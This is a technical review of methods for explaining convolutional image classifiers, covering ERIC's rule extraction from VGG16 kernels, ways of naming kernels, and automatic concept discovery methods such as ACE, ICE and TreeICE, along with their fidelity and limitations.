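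The average loss is 9.9 points on the validation images and 9.5 on the test images, but it varies widely between tasks. The rules lost at least 10 points on all three tasks that include both driveways and streets, although the networks themselves were 88 to 93% accurate on them. One possible reason is that both scenes show houses, walls and parked cars, so the network may distinguish them by how strongly certain kernels respond, and binarisation removes that information. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the rules also lost 15.5 points on the task with forest roads, highways and streets, which has no driveways.

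According to the paper's abstract, the accuracy of the rules correlates with that of the network, a finding based on averages over all the layers and depths tested. At the best setting, the correlation between the two accuracy columns in the table is only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For example, the network for desert roads, driveways and streets was the second most accurate of the ten, but its rules ranked seventh. A user therefore can't predict how well the rules will work from the network's accuracy.

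The table also leaves out the rules' fidelity, which Townsend and colleagues report only in graphs of averages. Limits on fidelity are calculated here from the accuracies, in the same way as for the soft decision tree.

| Classes | Lowest possible fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, forest, street | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| Desert, forest, highway | 62.9% | 99.9% |
| Driveway, forest, street | 60.5% | 78.7% |

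The rules for desert roads, forest roads and highways are almost exactly as accurate as their network, but could still give a different answer from it on more than a third of the images.

Results on the training images suggest that this near-tie is partly luck. On those images, the same network was 95.0% accurate and the rules 85.0%, so they disagreed on at least one image in ten. The other tasks show a similar pattern. On average, the networks' accuracy fell from 97.9% on training images to 87.9% on test images, while the rules' accuracy fell from 80.6% to 78.3%. The networks had probably memorised details of their training photographs that a list of active kernels does not preserve. Those details help the networks less on new photographs, so the rules come closer to their accuracy.

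### Longer rules, earlier layers and chains of layers

The rules lost about 15 points of validation accuracy on average across all layers and depths. Choosing the best layer and depth reduced the drop to about 10 points.

Deeper trees improved accuracy and fidelity, because longer rules can use more kernels to separate images, but they also made the rule-sets larger. The best depth, 5, was the largest that Townsend and colleagues tried for a single layer, so even longer rules might have been more accurate.

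Later layers generally gave better results than earlier ones. Townsend and colleagues suggest two reasons. Kernels in later layers respond to more abstract patterns that separate the classes better. Extracted rules also lead directly from their layer to the classes, so rules from layer 8, for example, leave out everything the network computes in layers 9 to 13.

Layer 10 was an exception to this trend and did unusually well. Layers 10 and 13 are the two in this range that feed into max-pooling, and ERIC measures their kernels after the pooling step. Pooling keeps the strongest response in each block of cells, which may reduce the effect of faint matches on the norm. The choice of layer had almost no effect on the size of the rule-set, probably because all six layers have 512 kernels.

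ERIC can also describe the layers between the entry point and the classes. If the entry point is layer 12, one set of rules leads from its kernels to those in layer 13, and a second set leads from layer 13 to the classes. For a new image, ERIC measures only the kernels in layer 12. The first set of rules determines which kernels in layer 13 count as active, and the rest count as inactive.

This gives a fuller account of the network, but errors can build up. If the rules give the wrong value for a kernel in layer 13, every later rule that uses it starts from a false condition. Unlike the layer-by-layer results of Odense and Garcez, ERIC's chained results include these accumulated errors.

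Townsend and colleagues started with layer 13 and added one layer at a time, back to layer 8. Accuracy fell with each added layer, though they still considered it reasonable. The program grew exponentially, even though they had raised α from 0.01 to 0.1 so that the trees stopped branching much sooner. Each extra layer may need rules for hundreds of kernels, whereas a single layer needs rules for only three classes.

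They ran the chained tests only on desert roads, forest roads and streets, the task with the best single-layer accuracy. Results for the harder tasks could be much worse.

### Reading the rules

The paper prints six of the 25 rules for that task. Their two-letter symbols seem to number the kernels like spreadsheet columns, with A as 0, Z as 25 and AA as 26. LW ("crowd") would then be kernel 334, and SG ("grass") would be kernel 500. This numbering reproduces the paper's own readings of rules 1 and 17, so it can also be used to translate most of the other symbols.

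| Rule | As printed | With the labels filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LW ∧ ¬SG → street | Crowd and no grass |
| 7 | CX ∧ ¬LW ∧ NI ∧ PO ∧ ¬SG → street | Wall, NI and PO, but no crowd and no grass |
| 10 | ¬CK ∧ DO ∧ ¬HV ∧ JB ∧ NI → forest | Tree tops, JB and NI, but no grey and no cliffs |
| 13 | ¬AC ∧ CK ∧ ¬DO ∧ NI ∧ ¬SG → forest | Grey and NI, but no tree trunks, no tree tops and no grass |
| 17 | ¬AC ∧ ¬DO ∧ ¬JJ ∧ SG → desert | Grass, but no tree trunks, no tree tops and no other trees |
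| 25 | AC ∧ ¬DO ∧ ID ∧ SG → desert | Tree trunks, ID and grass, but no tree tops |

Rule 1 is the familiar rule for streets. Rule 17, in words, is "if there is grass but there are no trees, it is a desert road". Parts and prototypes could not provide this kind of explanation, because three of the rule's four conditions require something to be missing.

These two rules are easier to follow than most. Rule 1 has only two conditions, while the average rule in this set has five. Rule 13, for forest roads, requires tree trunks and tree tops to be absent, and rule 25, for desert roads, requires tree trunks to be present. Both may describe the network correctly, but neither would help a reader understand it without further investigation. The paper also doesn't report how many images each rule covers, so readers can't tell which of the 25 cover the most images.

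The labels are also broader than the evidence behind them. The strongest images for the "grass" kernel mostly showed desert roads with patches of grass, and those for the "crowd" kernel all came from the street class. Rule 1 may therefore depend less on people and grass in general than on features typical of busy streets and grassy deserts. Townsend and colleagues see it as a strength that the network learned kernels that divide "street" into images with clear walls, cars or crowds, even though the training labels only distinguished three classes.

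Other kernels were harder to name. One responded to forest images with something in the middle, such as a car, a lake or some planks. The researchers called it "TreesMisc" (the "other trees" of rule 17) and suggested that it might represent a regularity that people have no word for.

The paper translates rule 7 as "grey, tree tops and animal, so forest", but the rule in its printed list has five conditions and predicts "street". Its reading of rule 10 also differs from the printed conditions. The list and the discussion may come from different runs.

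Second, some rules can apply at the same time. An image with active "crowd", "grey" and NI kernels, but no trees or grass, satisfies both rule 1 for streets and rule 13 for forest roads. This cannot happen with a single decision tree, where each image follows only one path, so ERIC probably grows a separate tree for each class. The paper doesn't explain which class ERIC picks when rules for different classes apply.

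Townsend and colleagues also looked at three test photographs that the network and the rules had misclassified in the same way:

| True class | Predicted class | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Forest road | Desert road | There was grass by the road, and too few trees to activate the tree kernels (rule 17) |
| Street | Forest road | Trees hid the walls of the houses, and there were no animals (rule 10) |
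| Forest road | Street | There were people and no grass (rule 1) |

In the first case, the photograph contained trees, but the rule treated them as absent because the kernels responded below the threshold, which is their average response.

These examples are useful because each suggests a reason for an error that a person could investigate. But the researchers picked only three photographs, and the network might have made the same mistakes for other reasons. A stronger test, which the paper doesn't include, would be to remove the people from the third photograph and check whether the network's answer changes along with that of the rules.

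### Rules that no person would use

Rule 1 identifies a street by the presence of people and the absence of grass. Humans don't recognise streets this way, but Townsend and colleagues defend the rule as reasonable for a network that classifies only three kinds of scene. They write that explaining how a machine "thinks" does not necessarily mean "that it thinks like a human".

This is a fair defence. If ERIC produced only sensible rules, users would not see any strange shortcuts the network had learned, which are often what they most need to know about. But the defence also means that a rule's plausibility is no longer evidence for or against it. An odd rule could come from something odd the network learned or from a bad extraction, and only comparing the rule with the network can show which.

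The paper compares the rules' answers with the network's, but its claim that the rules "faithfully represent" how the network thinks goes further than that comparison. The dense layers of VGG16 add up thousands of graded responses, and no step checks whether a crowd is present and grass is absent. The rules are a much simpler procedure that often reaches the same answer. At best, they agree with the network on between 85.0% and 95.6% of the test images, and on the rest they describe a decision the network did not make.

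Even an accurate rule applies only to the network it came from. If the classes also included highways, "people and no grass" could be a poor test for a street. Townsend and colleagues trained each of their ten networks from scratch, so kernel 334 in another network might not respond to crowds.

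## How can one tell what a symbol in a rule stands for?

Accuracy, fidelity and rule-set size don't depend on what the kernels are called, so checking a name requires separate evidence. If ERIC's "crowd" kernel really detected parked cars, readers of the rule for streets would misunderstand how the network recognises streets, but all three measures would stay the same.

### Do kernels detect things people have words for?

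In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked crowd workers to name the kernels of a network that recognises 205 kinds of scene. For each kernel, the workers looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut down to the region it responded to. They wrote a common theme and marked the images that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the kernels had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images.

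In the last convolutional layer, many kernels detected objects, although the training data had no object labels. Fifteen kernels detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. The number of kernels per object correlated more closely with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). However, 115 of the layer's 256 kernels detected no objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these may detect textures or parts, or that the network had not finished learning.

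*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a score. Its image collection, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers.

For each kernel, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It enlarges the activation map to the size of the image, keeps the region above the threshold, and compares this region with the labelled region for each concept. The score is called intersection over union (IoU):

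IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

Both counts are totals over the image collection. If a kernel's region has 100 pixels, grass covers 300 pixels, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50 / 350 = 0.14. A kernel qualifies as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept with that score.

This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. But the score also penalizes concepts that cover many pixels. The kernel's region covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so even a perfect detector of something that fills 10% of them would score only about 0.05. A low score can therefore result from a poor name or from a large object.

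Human raters found a clear meaning in 194 of the 256 kernels in the last convolutional layer of one network. They accepted the automatic name for 71% of these, compared with 91% for names people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, because Broden has too few words for simple colours and textures.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single kernels match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the layer do. They randomly rotated the layer, which turned each unit into a weighted mix of all 256 kernels. The rotated layer contains the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This supports ERIC's choice to assign symbols to single kernels rather than to arbitrary directions.

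A later study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), examined VGG16 at the same layer from which ERIC extracted its best rules. The layer's 512 kernels matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. To test whether the network used these kernels, the researchers set some of them to zero. The four that mattered most to the class "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers removed the 20 most important kernels, accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they removed the other 492 instead, accuracy was 77.7%. A short rule-set can mention only a few kernels per class, so it depends on a small number of kernels being nearly enough to recognise the class.

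That network had to distinguish 365 kinds of scene, though, and kernels that mattered to many of these classes matched concepts better than kernels that mattered to one or none. ERIC's networks for road scenes had only three classes, so their kernels may be harder to name than these results suggest.

The names and the symbols also cover different ranges of activation. A kernel's name comes from its strongest responses, while its symbol in ERIC is true whenever the norm is above average, which may be the case for about half of the images. A kernel whose ten strongest images all show crowds could also have an above-average norm for shop fronts. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, criticise labels based on the highest activations for this reason and label several ranges of activation instead. For a rule,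 the range just above the threshold may matter most, because the symbol changes from false to true there.

### Several concepts in one kernel

Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, argued that a network may spread one concept over several kernels. Their algorithm starts with a labelled object in a photograph and adds kernels one at a time, as long as each addition clearly improves the overlap between the object and the region the kernels respond to. The overlap reached 0.80 for a bed in one bedroom, but averaged 0.32 over all the objects they tested.

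The algorithm chooses kernels separately for each photograph and is given the object's location, so a high score does not show that the same group of kernels stands for beds in general. Lee and colleagues describe more direct evidence from Fong and Vedaldi, who found that a weighted combination of kernels represents a concept better than a single kernel.

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) cites Xie and colleagues for the claim that one kernel may represent several concepts, but does not test it. The closest it comes is an illustration in which a kernel responds to a cat's face or fur in one photograph and to nothing recognisable about the cat in another.

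Mu and Andreas tested this in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). They used the same overlap score as Network Dissection, but labelled kernels with formulas that join up to ten concepts with "and", "or" and "not". There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search keeps the ten best at each step and extends each with another concept. Across the 512 kernels in the last convolutional layer of a scene network, the average score rose from 0.059 with single-concept labels to 0.099 with formulas.

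For one kernel, the best single name was "bullring", with a score of 0.05, just enough to count as a detector. The best formula scored 0.17 and listed baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but not football fields. Anyone who read "bullring" in a rule would have been badly misled about what the kernel detects.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 kernels and their formulas by hand. They judged that 40 of them (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the other 88 kernels, 50 detected things with an obvious connection, such as different kinds of tower, and 10 detected a restricted version of a concept, such as water that is not blue. The remaining 28 detected a consistent visual pattern that no label named. For example, the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape" described vertical rails.

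A formula can also look strange because the search missed a better one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds the highest-scoring formula of a given length. When the labelled concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the formulas from earlier searches were not the highest-scoring ones.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) looks for kernels with several meanings in networks trained on ImageNet. It found a kernel in ResNet-50 that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The method first looks for kernels that matter to at least two classes. Such a kernel may still have only one meaning, since a kernel that detects dogs would matter to many breeds. The method therefore checks which kernels in the previous layer cause the response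 for each class. If they are largely the same, the kernel probably detects something the classes share. For clocks and cauliflowers, the patterns of contributing kernels had a cosine similarity of 0.47, below the chosen limit of 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues then split such kernels in two by removing the connections that mainly serve the other class. A third, correcting kernel keeps the network's output unchanged. On average, the new kernel for a concept responded to images of its own class at 114 or 125% of the original strength, and to images of the other class at −9 or −21%. Splitting kernels before binarisation might give ERIC symbols with clearer meanings, though Hesse and colleagues did not extract rules. The method works only if the two concepts belong to different classes, so it would not split a kernel that responds to both walls and parked cars within "street".

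A common explanation for kernels with several meanings is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has kernels. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such kernels also appear in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. Adding kernels may therefore not give each one a single meaning. In the Network Dissection experiments, tripling the last layer from 256 to 768 kernels produced many more detectors, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts further.

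How much an incomplete label distorts a rule depends on whether the condition is negated. Suppose kernel K is active for clocks or cauliflowers but is labelled "clock". Reading K as "there is a clock" is wrong for images that contain a cauliflower but no clock. Reading ¬K as "there is no clock" is correct but incomplete, because ¬K also excludes cauliflowers.

### Naming kernels for faces and chest X-rays

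Ngan and colleagues extended ERIC with a more systematic way to name kernels. They take the ten training images with the highest norms for a kernel, combine their activation maps and lay the result over an image as a heat map, which they call a kernel fingerprint. This works only if the feature is in roughly the same place in every image, as the right eye is in front-facing portraits and the left lung is in chest X-rays. A crowd can be anywhere in a street, so its fingerprint would be blurred.

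A fingerprint shows where a kernel responds but not what it responds to. To find out, the researchers plotted the kernel's norm for every training image and compared the images with the highest and lowest norms. The fingerprint of one kernel, QE, covered the jaw. The faces with the highest norms had angular jawbones and those with the lowest had rounded ones, so they labelled QE "angular jawbone" and ¬QE "rounded jawbone". Looking at both extremes improves on ERIC's original method because it gives some evidence of what the negated condition means.

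They trained VGG16 networks on three tasks with Elite BackProp, a method that ties each class to a few strongly responding kernels, and allowed at most three literals per rule. The first task was to tell male from female faces, with 2,000 training images. The other two were to detect pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs) and COVID-19 from X-rays. The figures for the X-ray tasks are averages over several networks.

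| Task | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female face | 93.0% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| Pleural effusion or healthy | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| COVID-19 or healthy | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

With two classes, these figures also show how often the rules or the network was right when they disagreed. For faces, they disagreed on 8.9% of the images: 7.3% where the network was right and only 1.6% where the rules were.

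Ngan and colleagues read one of the face rules, ¬QE ∧ ¬DD ∧ LC → female, as a rounded jawbone, shallow cheeks and a prominent brow ridge. They note that research on how people perceive gender also emphasises the jaw, chin and brows. The names are less certain than this agreement suggests, because elsewhere in the paper LC means an arched eyebrow or a prominent brow ridge. A drawing guide that the paper cites treats arched brows as feminine and prominent bones as masculine, so the two meanings of LC are associated with opposite genders.

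The kernels may also be responding to make-up. A decision tree that used only labels for make-up and accessories was 94.1% accurate, slightly better than the network. Ngan and colleagues argue that the kernels respond to anatomy, but a fingerprint over the brow and eyelid would look much the same if they responded to eye make-up. Editing the make-up out of some photographs and measuring the norms again would be a better test.

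Fingerprints from X-rays are harder to name by eye, so the researchers grouped them automatically. They shrank each one to a 12 by 12 grid, reduced the 144 numbers to three with principal component analysis (which keeps the directions of greatest variation), and used k-means to group nearby points into five clusters. Four clusters corresponded to parts of the chest: the mediastinum (the central area that contains the heart), the region where the heart meets the diaphragm, the centre and edges of the lungs, and the diaphragm. The fifth, which the researchers called "redundant", had no clear location and contained 66% of the fingerprints.

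One rule for pleural effusion was DH ∧ ¬IB ∧ ¬N → healthy. According to the plots, DH is high when the edges of the lungs are clear, IB when there is haziness near the heart or the heart looks enlarged, and N when there is whiteness in the lower left lung. Read this way, the rule makes medical sense. But the main text associates DH with a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung, which is a sign of fluid, and IB with a normal, pear-shaped heart. With those names, the rule would mean that a sign of fluid and an abnormal heart indicate good health. A symbol's name therefore has to specify whether it describes high or low values, as well as which feature it refers to.

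For COVID-19, the researchers reused the clusters from pleural effusion to sort the fingerprints of five new networks. The same four regions appeared, with fewer kernels for the mediastinum and more for the area where the heart meets the diaphragm. The locations carried over, but a kernel for the edges of the lungs could be responding to different signs in the two diseases, and the researchers still needed new plots to name those signs.

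They also checked which clusters the networks needed by setting kernels to zero. Removing a random 60 to 70% of the kernels hardly affected accuracy. For pleural effusion, removing just the two clusters around the heart reduced accuracy to chance, while keeping only the mediastinum and lung clusters preserved very high accuracy. This supports the clusters, though it tests groups of kernels and not individual names.

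The most important finding for COVID-19 concerned a kernel called MC, which appeared in the rule ¬MC ∧ NY ∧ ¬ET → COVID-19. NY stands for haziness around the lower spine, and ¬ET for haziness at the edges of the lungs. MC was high for sharp images with a black background and low for greyer ones, a difference unrelated to anatomy, yet it separated the healthy training images from those with COVID-19. The two sets came from different collections, so the greyness probably reflected the source of the images. The rules had 99.7% fidelity, and only the attempt to name their symbols revealed the problem.

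It is less clear how much the network itself relied on greyness. Removing the whole "redundant" cluster, which included MC, barely affected the accuracy of the COVID-19 networks. Other kernels may also carry information about greyness, or the rule-learning algorithm may have picked MC because it separates the classes well, even though the dense layers hardly use it.

### Automatic names in NeSyFOLD

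NeSyFOLD names only the kernels that appear in its rules. It uses ADE20K, a collection in which people have marked the object at every pixel. For each kernel, the algorithm takes the ten images with the highest norms, enlarges the activation maps and uses them to mask the images, so that only the regions with a response remain visible. It then scores every concept in each image:

score = (pixels of the concept in the visible region) / (pixels in the visible region)

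Padalkar and colleagues call this score IoU, but it divides by the visible region rather than the union. If a kernel responds to 100 pixels and all of them lie on a wall of 1,000 pixels, the wall scores 1 here but would score 0.1 in Network Dissection. The NeSyFOLD score doesn't fall when a kernel misses most of an object, which favours large things such as walls and sky.

The algorithm adds up each concept's scores over the ten images and rescales the totals. The label consists of the top concept and every other concept within a fixed margin of it. In one example, the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer:

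| Margin | Lowest score allowed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | cabinets |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | cabinets, door |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | cabinets, door, drawer |

With a margin of 0.1, the label in the rules is "cabinets1 door1". The numbers distinguish kernels that share a concept, so the next kernel for cabinets would be labelled "cabinets2".

Unlike Network Dissection, the algorithm has no minimum score and always produces a name. It would name a kernel that responds to image greyness after whatever objects happened to be in its ten images. The label also doesn't specify how its concepts combine. "Cabinets1 door1" could mean a scene with both, a scene with either, or something they have in common, such as flat panels.

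To test the labels, Padalkar and colleagues used three tasks, each with three kinds of scene, and margins of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. For each test image that the rules classified correctly, they took the rule that had applied and looked at the image through the mask of each active kernel in that rule. They counted a label as a fit if they could see at least one of its concepts.

Wider margins made labels fit more often, but this is almost guaranteed when a label needs only one visible concept to fit. A label listing every object in ADE20K would nearly always fit but would be uninformative. The results for networks trained with Elite BackProp were more encouraging because their labels fitted more often overall while containing fewer concepts.

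The test is also lenient in other ways. The researchers judged the fit themselves, and they left out misclassified images, where a wrong name might be most likely and a reader would most want an explanation. They also checked only active kernels. A condition such as "not bed" is supposed to indicate that a bed is absent, so testing it would require looking for beds in images where the kernel is inactive.

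Methods of this kind can only name objects on a fixed list. Lee and colleagues describe two alternatives. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to choose from 20,000 common English words, and MILAN writes a short description of the image regions that activate a kernel most. Both still name a kernel based on the images that activate it most strongly.

To find out what supports a symbol in a particular image, *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead blurs a region and checks whether the symbol becomes false. If it stays true, the method tries a larger region. The symbols also stand for single features being active, but with a separate threshold for each class, because one feature may mean different things in different classes. In one network, a single feature helped to explain predictions in 534 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

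This shows that the symbol depends on something in the region, which an overlap score cannot show. But if a feature is only just above its threshold, blurring almost anything relevant could switch it off. A large region may also contain several objects. A person still has to look at the accepted regions and decide what they have in common.

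## Can concepts be found automatically and combined into rules?

TCAV only tests concepts that a user has thought of, and it cannot show how the network combines them. ERIC's rules show how the network combines kernels, but those kernels may have no clear meaning. Researchers have tried to overcome these limits by searching a network's activations for concepts and by learning rules over concepts instead of kernels.

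### Finding concepts in pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE that needs no example pictures of a concept. It starts with photographs of one class (50 were enough in their experiments) and has three steps:

1. ACE cuts each photograph into patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It does this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 patches per photograph, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
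2. It enlarges every patch to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records the activations at one layer. A clustering algorithm groups patches with similar activations, and ACE drops those that fit their group poorly.
3. It treats each group as the example pictures for a concept and calculates the group's TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 of the classes that Inception V3 recognises. Tyres and the police logo were among the most important concepts for police vans. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The researchers then checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

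The groups still need names. When 30 people described groups in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. ACE also inherits the weaknesses of the TCAV score.

The researchers therefore tested the concepts more directly by changing the images. The network kept about 80% of its original accuracy when only the five most important concepts were visible. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. This is good evidence that the concepts matter, although images with large parts missing are unlike anything the network saw in training.

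In another test, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 40% of these images correctly for over half of the classes, and more than 80% for 20 classes. Random guessing would get 0.1% right. For classes like these, a rule about how the parts are arranged could include a condition that isn't necessary for the network to classify the image correctly.

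### Are the concepts enough?

ACE ranks concepts but doesn't show whether the list leaves anything out. A class could have ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still depend mostly on something else. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this by discarding everything except the concepts and checking how much of the network's accuracy survives:

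completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

To calculate it, they first score how closely the activations at each position of a layer match each concept's direction, and set weak matches to zero. With 49 positions and ten concepts, this gives 490 scores. A small extra network learns to turn these scores back into activations for the whole layer, and the original network's remaining layers use those activations to make the prediction.

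One of their examples is a CNN that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts together had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, these concepts alone give an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or about 89%.

Concepts that look useless separately can be essential together. Suppose a network answers "yes" when an odd number of three concepts are present, and each concept appears in half of the images, independently of the others. Knowing whether two of the concepts are present doesn't help predict the answer, so any two have a completeness of 0, while all three have a completeness of 1. TCAV might not detect any of the three, because adding a concept raises the output for some images and lowers it for others.

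Yeh and colleagues also divide the credit among concepts. They add the concepts one at a time in every possible order and average how much each one raises the completeness. In this example, completeness rises only when the last concept is added, whichever it is, so each gets a third of the credit.

To find concepts, they search for directions that maximise completeness, rewarding those close to real image patches and penalising those that resemble each other. They tested this on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. People identified all five shapes from the patches nearest to each concept, but only three from ACE's patches. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the new concepts were more complete than those from the other methods, partly because only this search optimises for completeness. One concept was grass, which mattered for squirrels, rabbits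 and bobcats.

Completeness compares accuracies rather than individual answers, so it differs from fidelity. A high score also doesn't show how the network combines the concepts, because the extra network can combine them in complicated ways before the original layers process the result. Completeness remains a goal in newer work such as *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026).

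### Concepts as mixtures of kernels

ACE assigns each patch to one group, so it loses information about patches that fall between groups and ignores patches that don't fit any group. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, which avoids this by describing the activations at each position as a mixture of concepts.

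ICE uses non-negative matrix factorisation. Let V be a table with one row for each position in each image and one column for each kernel. The method looks for two smaller tables, S and P, such that

V ≈ S × P

Each row of P describes a concept by how strongly each kernel responds to it, and S gives the amount of each concept at each position. Neither table can contain negative numbers, so concepts can add up but cannot cancel each other out.

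For example, suppose there are three kernels and two concepts, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A position with activations (4, 3, 3) is exactly two parts of the first concept and one part of the second, because 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). In a real network the match is rarely exact, and the explanation leaves out the difference.

ICE works best at the last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-50. After that layer, the network only averages each activation map and calculates a weighted sum for each class. Each concept therefore has the same weight for a given class in every image. A class score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, a constant and the error left by the factorisation.

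Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the activations from the concepts, passed them through the rest of the network and compared the predictions with the original ones. This gives a measure of fidelity, which ACE lacks. They compared factorisation with clustering and principal component analysis, using between 5 and 50 concepts. Principal component analysis had the highest fidelity, factorisation came close, and clustering was worst. They still preferred factorisation because people found its concepts more meaningful. The fidelity test was fairly easy because it considered only five candidate classes at a time.

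Like ProtoPNet, ICE explains a class by a weighted sum. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, replaced the sum with a decision tree and called the method TreeICE. It averages each concept's scores over an image and trains a tree to predict the network's answer from these averages. Each node shows five example pictures, and the image's path through the tree depends on whether it is similar to them. For instance, one path to the olive-sided flycatcher requires two concepts together.

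They tested both versions on a ResNet-50 for recognising birds, with 4 to 14 species and 5 to 30 concepts. The averages were:

| | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Not applicable | 97.75% |
| Weighted sum (ICE) | 88.93% | 88.50% |
| Decision tree (TreeICE) | 78.71% | 78.67% |

The tree's fidelity was about 10 points lower than the weighted sum's, although both used the same concepts. One likely reason is that the network's last step is itself a weighted sum, which ICE copies directly but a tree can only approximate with a series of thresholds. The tree did better only when there were just five concepts, where its fidelity stayed above 50% while the weighted sum's fell as low as 20%.

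However, the tree was easier to use. In a test with 70 people, those who saw trees predicted the network's answer correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for people who saw weighted sums. The test tasks involved only four species, and both methods had their highest fidelity with four species or fewer, so the result may not extend to larger problems.

### Rules about where things are

A tree over concept scores can express "a beak and no red wing", but not "the beak is above the wing". Such spatial relations sometimes define a class. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) give the example of a tower, whose windows are above each other, and a bungalow, whose windows are side by side.

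To test whether rules could capture this, they created pictures of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their normal places or swapped around. They trained three networks to tell the two apart, and all were more than 99% accurate. Both classes contained the same parts, so the networks had to use the arrangement.

People supplied the concepts by marking eyes, noses and mouths in pictures, 500 for each concept. Rabold and colleagues then trained a linear classifier for each, much like the one behind a CAV, but it makes a separate prediction at each position in the activation maps. Repeated training gave slightly different directions, so they averaged the results of 15 runs. The output is a rough map of where the network's activations indicate, say, a nose.

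The next step turns these maps into a list of facts about each picture. The method takes the centre of the largest marked area as the part's position, or the centres of the two largest areas for the eyes. It then compares positions, counting one part as above another if it is higher and not too far to the side. A list might read "contains a nose, contains a mouth, the nose is above the mouth".

Inductive logic programming then learns rules from these lists. The program starts with one face and writes the most specific rule that covers it. It then looks for a shorter, more general rule that covers many faces and few non-faces, sets aside the faces that rule covers, and repeats with those that remain. The researchers used only 100 pictures for this step, the ones the network classified with the least certainty.

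The rule for VGG16 was, in words, "if there is a nose above a mouth, and something else above the nose, it is a face". The "something else" has to be an eye, because only the eyes are left. The rule doesn't need to mention the second eye, because if the four parts only swap places, the normal face is the only arrangement with the nose above the mouth and another part above the nose.

| Network | Fidelity of the rules |
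|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.05% |
| VGG16 | 99.60% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.75% |

These figures are much higher than TreeICE's, but the task made high fidelity almost inevitable. The networks were more than 99% accurate, so any rule that correctly describes a normal face would agree with them more than 99% of the time, however they reached their answers. The results show that the activations contain enough information to locate the parts, but not that the networks compare the positions of a nose and a mouth.

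Rabold and colleagues describe their dataset as constructed and their study as preliminary. Their method assumes that every picture contains the same number of each part, which is reasonable for faces but not for windows or trees. They also knew in advance which three concepts were sufficient, and they note that a poor choice could lower the fidelity.

### When a concept is missing

Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, studied a similar method and tested what happens when the concepts are insufficient. They used artificial drawings of trains and three networks, each recognising one type of train (A, B or C).

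Their work builds on an earlier method for cases where experts have already written an ontology, a set of formal definitions that link concepts to each other. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* (Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes both versions. A small mapping network takes the main network's activations as input and predicts whether one concept is present. If the mapping networks detect the concepts "long train" and "freight train", and the ontology defines a long freight train as type B, a reasoning program can combine these facts to justify the answer "type B". All the justifications were correct for 85.5 to 94.2% of images, depending on the network.

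Some concepts depended on only a few activations. For "war train", the researchers reduced the mapping network's inputs from 10,480 activations to 4, and its accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.3%. Other concepts were spread across many more activations, such as "freight wagon", which still needed 2,374 in one of the networks.
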